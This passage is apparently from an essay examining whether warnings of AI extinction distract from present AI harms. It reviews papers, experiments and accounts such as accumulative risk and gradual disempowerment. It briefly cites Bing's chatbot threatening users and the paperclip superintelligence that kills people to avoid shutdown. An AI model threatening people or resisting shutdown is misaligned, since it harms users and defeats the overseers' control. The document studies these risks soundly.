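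Suppose a newspaper prints 100 articles a month about the effects of AI, 20 on catastrophe and 80 on present harms, and then increases the number on catastrophe to 50. If the editor never prints more than 100 in total, articles on present harms fall to 50. If readers' interest leads the editor to print 160, articles on present harms rise to 110, but their share of the coverage falls from 80 per cent to 69 per cent. In that case, two people could disagree about whether alarm had crowded out present harms because one looked at the number of articles and the other at their share.

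Counts of research papers present the same difficulty. *Whose Safety?* (Silva 2026), written with Serena Oduro of the research institute Data & Society, used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, while ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213. Ethics papers stayed between 5 and 7 per cent of the total, but their share at the mainstream conferences had fallen to 4.2 per cent by 2025. Defenders can cite the near-fourfold growth and sceptics the fall in share, but neither figure shows what ethics researchers would have published without the boom in safety.

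### Four ways alarm might distract

Critics usually make the diversion claim in newspapers and interviews, where they have little room to spell it out. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rebuilt it as a formal argument, which in shortened form goes:

1. Discussion of existential risk has four effects: (a) it increases hype and investment in AI; (b) technology executives dominate public debate about policy while calling for self-regulation; (c) AI companies frame public discussion around future risks; (d) political leaders focus their laws on future AI.
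2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today.
3. Therefore it distracts from that harm.

They ask three questions about each effect: whether it exists, whether alarm caused it, and whether it would divert attention from present harms.

Funding for generative AI, meaning programs that produce content such as text and images, rose nearly eightfold in 2023 to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues see no evidence that alarm was responsible. They think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the alarm, and they add that extra investment could also support work on present harms. The ChatGPT explanation is a good one, though it does not rule out a smaller contribution from alarm. Increased investment is also a poor fit for the question about distraction, because the concern in the *Nature* editorial here was a race between nations.

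Swoboda and colleagues point out that academics, politicians and philanthropists, as well as executives, signed the 2023 statement on extinction. They attribute the executives' prominence to wealth and power, which gave tobacco and energy companies similar influence long before AI. But those industries usually played down the dangers of their products. If companies normally do this, AI executives' warnings that their products could kill everyone need further explanation. Ball's complaint was about whom television presenters invite and believe, and a list of signatories is poor evidence of that. The critics, for their part, assume that executives are asking to regulate themselves, but by September 2026 Anthropic was asking for a national law.

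Swoboda and colleagues found little sign that companies framed public debate around future risks. When Google's Gemini produced historically inaccurate pictures in February 2024, the company's chief executive called them "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. That July, news broke that whistleblowers had accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from reporting safety risks to regulators, which suggests the company wanted less talk about harm of any kind. These two anecdotes are weak evidence, because a company can apologise for a scandal, silence its staff and still talk about superintelligence in public. In September 2026 the heads of the largest laboratories did help to put future risks at the centre of debate. Swoboda and colleagues argue more convincingly that a company hoping to escape regulation would take a risk by frightening people, because voters may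 then demand rules for everything AI does.

The evidence about politicians comes from 2023 and 2024. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, disinformation, fraud and lost jobs. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills against deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risk, partly because it overlooked smaller, specialised models that might be just as disruptive. By the time Swoboda and colleagues published the paper in *Ethics and Information Technology* in November 2025, President Trump had revoked Biden's order and Newsom had signed a different bill on catastrophic risk. The older examples still show that politicians could deal with present harms while extinction was in the news, but not how many more bills on present harms would have passed otherwise.

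The British government's AI Safety Summit of 2023 emphasised existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues think this was unsurprising, because international meetings deal with global problems, and a climate summit likewise puts warming ahead of habitat loss. A sceptic could answer that algorithmic discrimination also crosses borders, because poorer countries often use algorithms built in richer ones.

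Swoboda and colleagues argue that even if all four effects were real, they would not necessarily cause significant distraction, because attention and resources are not always fixed. They admit that some choices conflict. Someone worried about today's models might pay to remove bias and toxic language from the training data, while someone worried about extinction might consider that a waste of money. They conclude that the diversion claim is largely unsupported, which is weaker than saying it is false.

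To show that alarm helps other concerns, they rely heavily on one study of web searches, funding and similar measures, which they cite against both premise 2 and the conclusion. Häggström uses the same study but warns that it has too many confounding factors to support strong conclusions about cause and effect. Its author posted the study online in December 2023, so it could cover only the first months after that year's two public statements.

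The reconstruction makes the critics' task harder than it needs to be. Read strictly, premise 1 is false if one of the four effects is missing, although a single real effect might be enough to divert attention. The reconstruction also leaves out the mechanism that Jecker and colleagues proposed, in which bias looks trivial beside extinction. One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter asking for a pause. By Jecker's standard that is a secondary interest, like an executive's shares. It gives readers a reason to check the argument closely but does not make any premise true or false.

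None of this answers the omission claim, because the four effects concern what people discuss, fund or pass laws about. A critic could abandon all four claims and still object that analyses of catastrophe ignore people like Uber's managers, who rarely checked on their drivers. Swoboda and colleagues widen this gap by limiting "existential risk" to extinction. They note that philosophers also count an unrecoverable dystopia, but they use the narrower definition because most of the debate does. It excludes permanent tyranny, the existential risk in which institutions and power matter most obviously.

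### Human failings as the real danger

They come closer to the omission claim when they discuss what they call the Argument from Human Frailty. A frailty here is any ordinary limitation of people or organisations, such as poor foresight, recklessness or self-interest. Designers may neglect the quality of their data, users may trust a program too much, and regulators may favour one interest over another. According to the argument, AI can threaten humanity's existence only in combination with such failings, so people can reduce the threat by reducing the failings, which they have good reasons to do anyway. The argument's conclusion is that there is little need to spend much on scenarios in which a superintelligence takes over.

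Swoboda and colleagues agree that many serious risks would shrink if people dealt with familiar human failings. But they argue that society can work on those failings and on AI takeover at the same time, and that somebody may have to study takeover to find out which failings matter most. They also doubt that every catastrophe must be someone's fault. Research groups that have no contact with one another could each do something sensible, and the combined results could still be dangerous. A critic may answer that combining results carelessly is also a failing. Swoboda and colleagues reply that, by that standard, every accident with any technology comes down to human failing, and the advice to reduce human failing is too general to act on.

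They also reply that the problem is hard. Humanity may get only one chance to handle a superintelligence, and people may be too limited to monitor one. Hinton and Yann LeCun, another founder of modern AI, disagree so widely about the danger that at least one of them must be badly wrong.

These replies succeed against the argument as they present it, but most context sceptics do not need its conclusion. Jecker and colleagues want people to take existential risk seriously, and Raji and Dobbe want safety researchers to study engineering practice as well as theory. Advice about human failing is also not empty once somebody names the failing, as at Uber, where the remedy was closer supervision. If the reason to study takeover is to learn which failings matter, the study has to include managers, inspectors and competitors as well as a machine. Swoboda and colleagues also suggest that people's limitations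 may call for more drastic steps, but the same limited people would have to carry those steps out, so a great deal depends on how well actual institutions work.

"Frailty" also understates the fault in some of what sceptics have in mind. Raji and Dobbe described builders who gain from the harm, and more foresight would not stop such builders.

### Whether one worry helps another

Other defenders go further and argue that work on extinction and work on present harms support each other. Brauner and Chan (2023), academics who helped write the statement on extinction and collect signatures for it, made this case in the *Time* article *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*. They trace both kinds of danger to the same causes. One is that developers do not know how to make AI systems reliably behave as intended. Their example is the health program that underestimated Black patients' needs.

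Competitive pressure combined with limited accountability is another cause shared by AI's present harms and a possible catastrophe. Microsoft rushed out its Bing chatbot, which threatened and insulted users. The Dutch tax authority replaced human judgement with AI risk profiles to save effort, and wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud, pushing them into poverty. Brauner and Chan expect the same pressures to put more capable systems in charge of factories, companies and armies. If those systems had goals that conflicted with humanity's, they could cause human extinction.

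Brauner and Chan propose four remedies that would help with both present harms and the risk of extinction: more democratic control over computing power and data, independent audits of AI laboratories, human oversight of critical decisions, and a shift of funding from making AI smarter towards safety and the study of social impacts. The Dutch case is a good test of how far these remedies serve both purposes. A government watching for very large uses of computing power would miss a tax office's risk profiles, which need very little. Auditors who visited only AI laboratories would miss them too. Human oversight could have helped, provided the officials had the time and authority to overrule the program. So two dangers can have a common cause and still need different remedies, and Brauner and Chan acknowledge that work on present harms sometimes differs from work on extinction.

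A sceptic could also dispute their diagnosis of the health program. The program judged need by past spending, as its developers had told it to. They had not asked why a health service spends less on some patients than on others, and better control over the program would not have answered that question.

Many defenders also expect alarm about AI catastrophe to reinforce people's other worries about AI. Somebody who learns that the factory next door might explode does not usually stop minding the smoke, and probably trusts the owner less than before. Häggström cites an experiment by Friedrich in which people who had first encountered AI safety concerns gave more support to work on AI ethics.

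This is a good answer to the claim that bias looks trivial beside extinction, but a weaker one to critics who worry about parliaments' limited time. A person can take on another worry without giving up the others, but a committee with ten hours has to divide them among issues. Defenders often concede that political attention can be limited in this way, and that a fixed budget forces a choice.

Safety measures can also do harm. Silva lists studies which found that toxic-language filters and alignment training harmed racial minorities, especially speakers of African American English. Unless someone checks for this, developers who use these methods to prevent a future harm can make a present one worse without knowing it.

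Some defenders think that working to prevent extinction helps with AI's other harms more than the reverse. In their view, halting the development of more powerful AI would slow job losses and other social upheaval as well as prevent extinction, whereas fixing biased hiring software would not change the risk of extinction. But a halt would not help everyone AI already harms. The triage program in the rural hospital would keep running with the same error rate, and the hospital would still be short of nurses.

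### How different the two fields are

Häggström finds the quarrel between AI safety and AI ethics strange because, in his view, they differ mostly in emphasis. Both study what AI does to society and how to make it turn out well. He wants people to stop using the labels "near-term" and "long-term", since many experts now expect the critical breakthroughs within years. He found that the requests for the other side to be quiet came overwhelmingly from people in AI ethics, though he had expected each side to accuse the other of stealing attention.

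One of his examples is a sentence from Hinton, who called superintelligent AI a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination but added that those were happening now and needed urgent attention. Häggström accuses Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres of maliciously cutting the last fourteen words when quoting it. Silva leaves out the same words.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) provides data for checking Häggström's impression. The researchers collected 3,555 papers from AI ethics and AI safety and had a language model score how far each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two. Papers that confronted the other side and rejected its framing made up 1.48 per cent of ethics papers and 0.34 per cent of safety papers. Häggström was therefore right about which field did this more often, but the difference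 is 26 papers against 6. More than 95 per cent of all the papers hardly engaged with the other field. The scores depend partly on judgement, since the researchers and the model agreed only modestly until the researchers reviewed the disagreements. The collection also leaves out social media, where much of the quarrel takes place.

A sceptic can attribute the imbalance to the growth of safety research rather than to ethics researchers being more quarrelsome. The number of safety papers grew nearly fortyfold in five years, and people in a field growing that fast have little reason to complain about where attention goes.

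Safety and ethics researchers may also differ in more than emphasis. Roytburg and Miller (2025) say in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* that safety researchers treat alignment as a problem of control and ethics researchers treat it as a problem of justice. When a system does harm, safety researchers tend to look for a badly specified goal, while ethics researchers ask whose interests the goal served. In a sample of 6,442 conference papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field.

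AI ethics and AI safety researchers may study the same topic for different reasons. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that both groups study how to explain a model's behaviour. Ethics researchers often want to give people an explanation they can act on, for instance after a program has refused them a loan. Safety researchers more often want to understand the model's inner workings so that they can monitor and control it. Even if the safety researchers succeeded completely, the rejected applicant would still have no way to appeal. Roytburg and Miller nevertheless think the two fields need each other, because a system must be just to be safe, and people must be able to control it for it to be just.

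Häggström also speculates about why many ethicists dismiss the risk of extinction on what he considers weak grounds. They may have called it science fiction so often that they have come to believe it, and longtermist talk about distant generations may have made the danger sound less urgent. He suggests that people who see society as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups struggle with a disaster that kills everyone equally. He calls this the most speculative part of his essay. Safety researchers' views could just as easily be explained this way, since they too have careers, friends and political beliefs. Besides, many catastrophes short of extinction would harm some people more than others, and somebody used to thinking about marginalised groups would be well placed to see whom.

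He proposes an alliance against accelerationists, who think caution and regulation are the greater danger. Torres distrusts this offer and expects safety researchers to join the race to superintelligence as soon as they believe they have solved alignment. Häggström rejects Torres's way of arguing but admits there is some evidence for the suspicion, since the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic continued that race after signing the statement on extinction.

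### Rivalry between groups

Some defenders suspect that people who say one worry "distracts" from another are usually concerned about which group gains standing, and seldom about limited attention. People rarely complain that talking about leaking pipes distracts from dirty water, because the same residents usually campaign about both. The complaint is more common when rival groups champion the two causes. On this account, when a politician acts on the risk of extinction, people who have warned about it for years gain standing and their critics look wrong. If the people who gain standing care less about bias, or seem to, the critics' causes suffer too.

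The separation between the two fields fits this explanation but does not prove it, since different training also keeps researchers apart. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) calls it simplistic to attribute the divide solely to financial interests and competition, though both contribute. Many sceptics have a simpler motive, since they think AI extinction is a fantasy and resent having to discuss it in, for example, an interview about wrongful arrests, whoever raised the subject.

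A sceptic could also argue that rivalry, which defenders cite as a reason to discount the diversion claim, is one way the claim could be true. Public concern may be able to grow, but a parliamentary committee has a limited number of places for witnesses and a minister has only a few advisers. If alarm leads committees and ministers to choose people who know a lot about models and little about benefits offices, present harms could get less attention in policymaking even if every opinion poll finds the public as worried about them as before.

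Defenders of alarm who take its rivalry with other concerns seriously advise their own side to argue for work on extinction risk without asking anyone to give up work on bias. Not everyone on that side has argued this way. When an interviewer asked Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, about dangers such as biometric surveillance in 2023, he answered that once humanity is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter" (quoted in Silva).

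## The case that social harms and catastrophe are one problem

Tegmark and the people who accuse him of distraction treat extinction and present harms as separate subjects. A third group thinks that present harms could lead to a catastrophe, and that choosing between the two therefore makes little sense. Its members have proposed at least three ways this could happen.

### Harms that wear society down

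In a 2023 CNN interview, Hinton distinguished his worries about existential risk from Gebru's, which he said were not "existentially serious". *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) cites this as an example of a common habit of sorting AI's dangers into two unrelated kinds. Kasirzadeh, a philosopher who later helped measure how rarely ethics and safety papers engage with each other, thinks this habit hides a way one kind of danger can turn into the other.

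Kasirzadeh calls the usual picture *decisive* risk, in which one overwhelming event kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The standard example is Bostrom's imaginary superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. It kills people so they can't switch it off, and turns their bodies into more paperclips. *Accumulative* risk is existential risk that builds up through many smaller, interacting harms. Each one leaves society a little less able to recover, until a shock it would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor.

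Her main illustration is a scenario set in 2040, which she calls the "perfect storm MISTER" after the initials of its harms. The first is manipulation. AI assistants tailor propaganda to each person and adjust it as opinions change, and forgeries are so common that reasoned public debate is nearly impossible. The second is insecurity. Criminals take over household devices and use them to attack power grids, amateurish laboratories use AI to design pathogens, and people can't tell whether a message from a friend is genuine. By this point the public would struggle to agree that an emergency was happening, let alone on a response.

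Surveillance then erodes trust. Citizens resist being watched, and governments respond by watching them more closely, which weakens democratic institutions. People also censor themselves, so officials are less likely to hear of problems. Meanwhile the economy becomes unstable. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and a basic income has fallen short because companies resisted the taxes to pay for it. The world has split into an American and a Chinese bloc, so countries have fewer partners to turn to. Finally, infringements of rights, including discriminatory profiling, deepen existing inequalities.

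Then a cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. The blackouts crash financial markets that were already unstable, and riots break out. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to work together to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communications make more errors as conditions change. Governments are too busy at home to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

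An invented example shows how much the earlier harms could matter. Suppose a country can recover from a long blackout if at least one of three things holds: people trust official instructions, households and banks have reserves, or neighbouring countries send help. If each fails 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all three fail in 0.1 per cent of blackouts. If years of smaller harms raise each figure to 50 per cent, all three fail in 12.5 per cent. Each blackout is then 125 times as likely to end in disaster, even though blackouts are no more frequent. Bringing one of the three back to 10 per cent would lower the risk to 2.5 per cent. In reality the failures would probably be linked, since a ruined economy also damages trust, and that would make all three more likely to fail together.

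The weakest step is the last one, from collapse to permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. The pandemic did show how fast a local problem can reach everyone, but it is also evidence of resilience, because most governments and economies recovered.

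She also considers the objection that her model is too complex to predict anything. She replies that the complexity is an advantage because it directs attention to interactions that need monitoring. This would be more convincing if anyone could say how much distrust or unemployment is dangerous, but Kasirzadeh leaves those thresholds to later research and suggests computer simulations as a next step. She concludes that there is "no inherent reason" to think accumulative risk less plausible than decisive risk, which is a modest claim, since she doesn't say how probable either is.

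### How AI could worsen older dangers

AI could contribute to an existential catastrophe without directly causing it. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) borrows Ord's term *risk factor* for something that makes such a catastrophe more likely or makes humanity worse at responding to one. A common example is a war between great powers, which humanity might survive but which could lead governments to build or use much worse weapons.

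Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen trace several paths from AI that already existed in 2022, or was close to existing, to dangers that people had identified long before:

- Rivalry over AI could become an arms race, and the tension could make a nuclear first strike or the development of biological weapons more likely. It could also tempt developers to neglect safety, which would raise the risk of losing control of a later, more powerful system.
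- Social media algorithms that promote anger and falsehood could leave legislatures too divided to act. They could also lead people to refuse vaccines in a pandemic or to reject measures against climate change.
- Surveillance could keep a repressive government in power permanently.
- Malicious users could apply AI to the design of a pathogen.
- Training large models uses energy and so adds to carbon emissions.

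In their diagram of these paths, relations between states affect five of the six sources of existential risk, whereas relations between a state and its citizens affect only one. They tentatively conclude that researchers should give priority to relations between states. They are right to call this conclusion highly uncertain, because the number of paths doesn't measure how dangerous each one is. For example, the path from training to climate change rests partly on an estimate of 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide for one language model, a tiny fraction of the world's emissions, while the path from rivalry to nuclear war could end in worldwide famine.

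One mechanism they expect is that an arms race will divert attention and money from other existential risks. They cite a warning that governments were focusing on COVID-19 at the expense of climate change and nuclear proliferation. So someone can think that present harms and catastrophe are connected and still believe that attention is limited. In their example an immediate crisis crowds out more distant ones, which is the reverse of what context sceptics fear.

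### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe in which nothing has to break down. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well mainly because they depend on people. Voting and consumer choice also help, but this dependence may matter more, and it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it. Companies need people as customers and workers. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP, and the share that goes to labour has been around 60 per cent for over a century. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse an order. Even destructive ideologies have needed enough living followers to keep spreading.

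AI that does all of this work better or more cheaply would end that dependence. Companies that insisted on human decisions would lose business to companies that did not, and governments would face the same pressure from their rivals. As wages shrank, people would matter less as customers. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, and if its police were automated, it would not need human officers willing to break up a demonstration.

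Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a *rentier state*, which lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing its people. It can ignore most of them while it buys the loyalty of the elite and the army. This is useful evidence because it concerns real governments, but there are exceptions such as Norway, which has a lot of oil and is still a democracy. That suggests strong institutions can survive a change in where the money comes from. But Norway still needs its people as workers, soldiers and officials, which it would not under full automation.

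Kulveit and colleagues argue that people can't count on the state to protect them from the economy, or on voters to protect them from the state, because influence can just as easily run in the opposite direction. Tobacco companies, for example, used their money to shape both laws and public attitudes. A remedy can also move the problem elsewhere. If the state pays everyone an income to replace lost wages, people can still buy food, but the government no longer depends on them and they have to rely on it for their income.

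In the milder version of the outcome, people live comfortably but have almost no say in what happens. In the severe version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until they struggle to meet their basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues count a permanent loss of influence as an existential catastrophe in either case. Such a loss could happen even if every AI system followed its instructions.

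### One harm, three roles

Surveillance plays a different role in each of the three accounts. Kasirzadeh argues that it destroys trust that society will need in a crisis. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that it makes an old danger, permanent tyranny, more likely. Kulveit and colleagues argue that automated surveillance reduces a government's need for human police and lets it stop a protest before it grows, so the government has less reason to care what people want.

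The warning signs differ as well. Kasirzadeh's society would show increasing damage, such as failing infrastructure and unstable markets. Gradual disempowerment could go unnoticed because GDP was rising, crime was falling and public services were working well. The failure of basic income helps to weaken society in Kasirzadeh's scenario, whereas its success could make people more dependent under gradual disempowerment.

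*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) obscures these differences by combining the two ideas under the heading "gradual loss of control". It defines this as a build-up of smaller disruptions until a critical event sets off a catastrophe, but its example, a society in which AI takes people's jobs until they can't afford to survive, includes no such event. It recommends managing most of this risk downstream, by controlling how society adopts AI and making sure that people's needs are met. Meeting those needs would help the unemployed but would not restore their influence over the government that was paying them.

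### Whether people would let it happen

In August 2026 Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticised both gradual accounts for leaving out much of what societies do. He argues in *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group treat technology as the driving force and the public as onlookers. In their scenarios, he says, every feedback loop makes matters worse and nobody organises effective opposition. This is the same omission claim, made here against writers who had set out to bring society into the analysis.

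Jedlička's counterexamples include the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, the later riots against threshing machines, and recent union action over AI in the creative industries. He also expects outcomes to differ between countries. The European Union, with its stronger protection for workers, may absorb job losses better than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party could restrict how companies use AI. He therefore doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues put it.

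He overstates his case a little. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries and mentions feedback that can contain a crisis, although neither has much effect in her scenario. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice what was happening and stop it. They think it would be hard, because companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. They also point out that unions lose bargaining power when employers can replace workers with AI.

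Much of this disagreement is about timing. Resistance has the best chance while employers and governments still need the people who are resisting. The Luddites had that advantage, but Jedlička concedes that revolts like theirs often had only a short-lived effect. He doesn't rule out disempowerment, but he thinks upheaval could interrupt it even after years of smooth progress. He uses the term *social singularity* for a point at which people react to the prospect of superintelligence strongly enough to change the course of AI before superintelligence arrives. If he is right, alarm about catastrophe helps determine whether it happens, so forecasts need to account for that alarm.

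### Joining the two concerns without a mechanism

One can also join the two concerns on moral or practical grounds, without claiming that one danger causes the other. In 2024, several commentaries responded to Jecker's "falling sky" article. Tumilty sided with her against longtermism, but two other commentaries tried to combine existential risk with present concerns.

Law, Syropoulos and Earp (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Existential Risk and Equity*, open by quoting MacAskill, who says that future people count, and Torres, who calls longtermism possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world. They acknowledge that extreme longtermism could permit neglecting or even harming much of the present population. They propose a "multigenerational bioethics" that considers the welfare of present and future generations together and draws on several ethical traditions. Jecker had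 already said something similar about solidarity between generations. The proposal rules out ignoring either group, but a health minister who accepted it would still have to decide how much to spend on each.

The other reply is more tactical. It accepts that existential risk attracts unusual attention but argues that this attention has not brought a matching share of resources or practical work. It proposes using the appeal of existential risk to interest people in AI ethics as a whole. The proposal depends on concern spreading from one subject to the other, which many defenders of alarm also expect.

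In September 2024, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues answered their commentators in *Stoking fears of AI X-Risk (while forgetting justice here and now)*. The title suggests that they still saw alarm as a threat to present concerns. Earlier that year, Jecker and colleagues had called for a focus "not just on AI safety but on AI justice". This included making automated decisions fairer and more transparent, and moving away from an economy that extracts data from people's bodies, purchases and art. Someone who starts from justice has reason to distrust the tactical reply, because it would do little about injustices unconnected to extinction.

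### Does the word "existential" still help anyone choose?

The word "existential" was already flexible before anyone applied it to accumulating harms. *Extinction of the human species* points out that Bostrom's definition covers the loss of humanity's "desirable future potential", and that people disagree about which futures are desirable. Almost any harm could weaken society if one follows its effects far enough. If that made a harm existential, the term would not help a regulator decide which harms to address first.

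Kasirzadeh tries to avoid this by saying that not all social risks have existential implications and limiting her hypothesis to "critically significant" ones, but without thresholds the regulator can't tell which those are. The blackout calculation suggests a rough test: what protection does a harm remove, and could anything else replace it? Forged emergency broadcasts would count, because they could make people ignore real ones. The biased hiring program would count only if it damaged trust on a large scale. The triage program in the rural hospital would almost certainly not count, although it harms 40 patients a year.

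Those patients have a claim to help whether or not their hospital matters to the survival of civilisation. If funders cared about present harms mainly as steps towards collapse, harms that don't lead there would lose out, and the competition this view was supposed to end would start again. None of the three accounts requires funders to think this way. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, for instance, call the existing work on AI's present harms "long overdue and highly merited". But researchers who need money would have a reason to exaggerate the connection between their subject and catastrophe.

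The label also has political uses. *Extinction of the human species* reports the concern that such high stakes could justify pre-emptive military action or authoritarian government. A government that classed misinformation as an existential risk would have a powerful argument for censorship. Kulveit and colleagues similarly warn that a state with the power to shape culture would be less accountable to its citizens.

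Whether the third position implies different action depends on which mechanism one accepts. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's account mostly provides new reasons for policies many people already wanted, such as arms control, better preparation for pandemics and efforts to reduce disinformation. It could still change priorities, for example by persuading AI safety researchers to spend more time on social media algorithms.

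Kasirzadeh makes the less common proposal that separate bodies monitor different sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for dangers to the whole banking system. She also wants central oversight of the most advanced AI. An ordinary regulator might check that a hospital's software is safe and fair. Under her scheme, someone would also check whether the hospital, the telephone network and the power company all rely on the same software and could fail together.

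The gradual disempowerment argument differs most from both AI ethics and AI safety. Suppose a government automates its benefits office, and the new system is accurate, treats every group fairly, explains its decisions and obeys its instructions. An AI ethics auditor and an AI safety tester might both approve it. Kulveit and colleagues would also want to know how many decisions people still made across the whole government, and whether officials could still refuse to carry out a bad policy. They propose tracking measures such as AI's share of GDP and the proportion of major corporate decisions made by AI systems, and limiting how much influence AI accumulates. But keeping people in work that machines do better is expensive, and a country that did it alone could fall behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

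## What alarm does to public concern, press coverage and funding

Even if present harms can grow into a catastrophe, warnings of extinction could still draw public concern, press coverage and funding away from those harms. Researchers know more about the effect on public concern than on coverage or funding, because they can choose which people read a warning but can't easily do the same with editors or foundations.

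### Three experiments with headlines

If Jecker and colleagues are right about contrast, people who have just read about extinction should care less about bias. Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in 2024. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports their three online experiments with 10,800 different people. The February experiment had 3,000 Americans, the May experiment had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the June experiment had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses in advance so that they could not pick one afterwards to fit the results.

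One group of participants read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about AI's immediate dangers, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines came from real news stories, but ChatGPT had rewritten them all in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in tone or political slant.

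Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Hoes and Gilardi concentrate on three measures. *Capability* was how likely participants thought AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it. *Likelihood* was how likely they thought the problem was to occur within ten years, and *impact* was how significant they thought it would be if it did. In February the researchers asked only about capability, but they came to suspect that this question mixed up likelihood and impact. They asked about those two separately in May and used all three measures in June.

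Participants worried more about immediate risks than existential ones throughout. They thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm, and more likely to cause it, even if they had just read about extinction. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd if they were picturing the end of humanity. Either the top of the scale was too low for them to rate extinction higher, or many of them weren't taking the scenario literally.

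The extinction headlines changed the ratings as follows:

| What participants rated | Scale | Experiment | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | February | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | June | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–10 | June | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | February | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
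| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–10 | June | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The P value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it upwards because they tested 69 hypotheses, and even if all of them were false, three or four would be expected to pass the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance.

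The headlines alarmed people, at least about what AI could do. Worry about immediate harms rose in six of the seven results, but only one of those increases is statistically reliable. The experiments are therefore poor evidence that alarm about extinction makes people more worried about other harms, though they are better evidence that it doesn't make people less worried.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in May, which only just missed the threshold. The contrast argument would predict this fall, since reading about extinction might make a wrongful arrest seem less serious without making it seem less likely. The June experiment did not replicate it. The margin of error in June, calculated from the P value, was about 0.3 points either way, which is compatible with a fall of up to 0.2 points but not with one of 0.4. June is also probably the better measurement, because participants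 rated every statement about each kind of risk, whereas in May each person rated only one. However, half the participants in May were British and none in June were, so Hoes and Gilardi could have missed an effect confined to British readers in the second experiment.

In the University of Zurich press release *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. Her description of the conclusion is more cautious than the article's title.

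That caution is right, because the experiments measured what people said after a single reading of headlines chosen for them, whereas readers normally see such headlines over years. The pause letter and the statement on extinction had already been published by February 2024, so even the control group was hardly free of alarm. Participants could also rate every risk highly, but editors, foundations and officials have to choose between risks because their space, money and time are limited. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank risks, which forces a choice, but they rest their conclusion on the ratings. Even the rankings only show what participants told researchers.

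### Whether people run out of worry

Psychologists call a more general version of the contrast argument the *finite pool of worry*. According to this hypothesis, people have limited emotional resources for worrying, so when they worry more about one threat they worry less about others.

The COVID-19 pandemic allowed researchers to test whether a new worry displaces older ones, because a frightening new threat reached almost everyone at once. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, tracked what people in the United States, Italy and China said they worried about and paid attention to, as well as news coverage and Twitter posts. As people worried more about the virus and paid it more attention, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry about it less. In Britain, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of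 “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 people in April 2019 and June 2020. They found little sign that concern about climate change had fallen, and their respondents considered it a bigger threat than the virus.

Other researchers have found the opposite. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people's mental health and sleep, cites evidence that worry about climate change fell during the pandemic and falls during armed conflicts. A rival hypothesis, *affect generalisation*, holds that worry about one danger spreads to others. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* compares the two hypotheses and describes the evidence as mixed.

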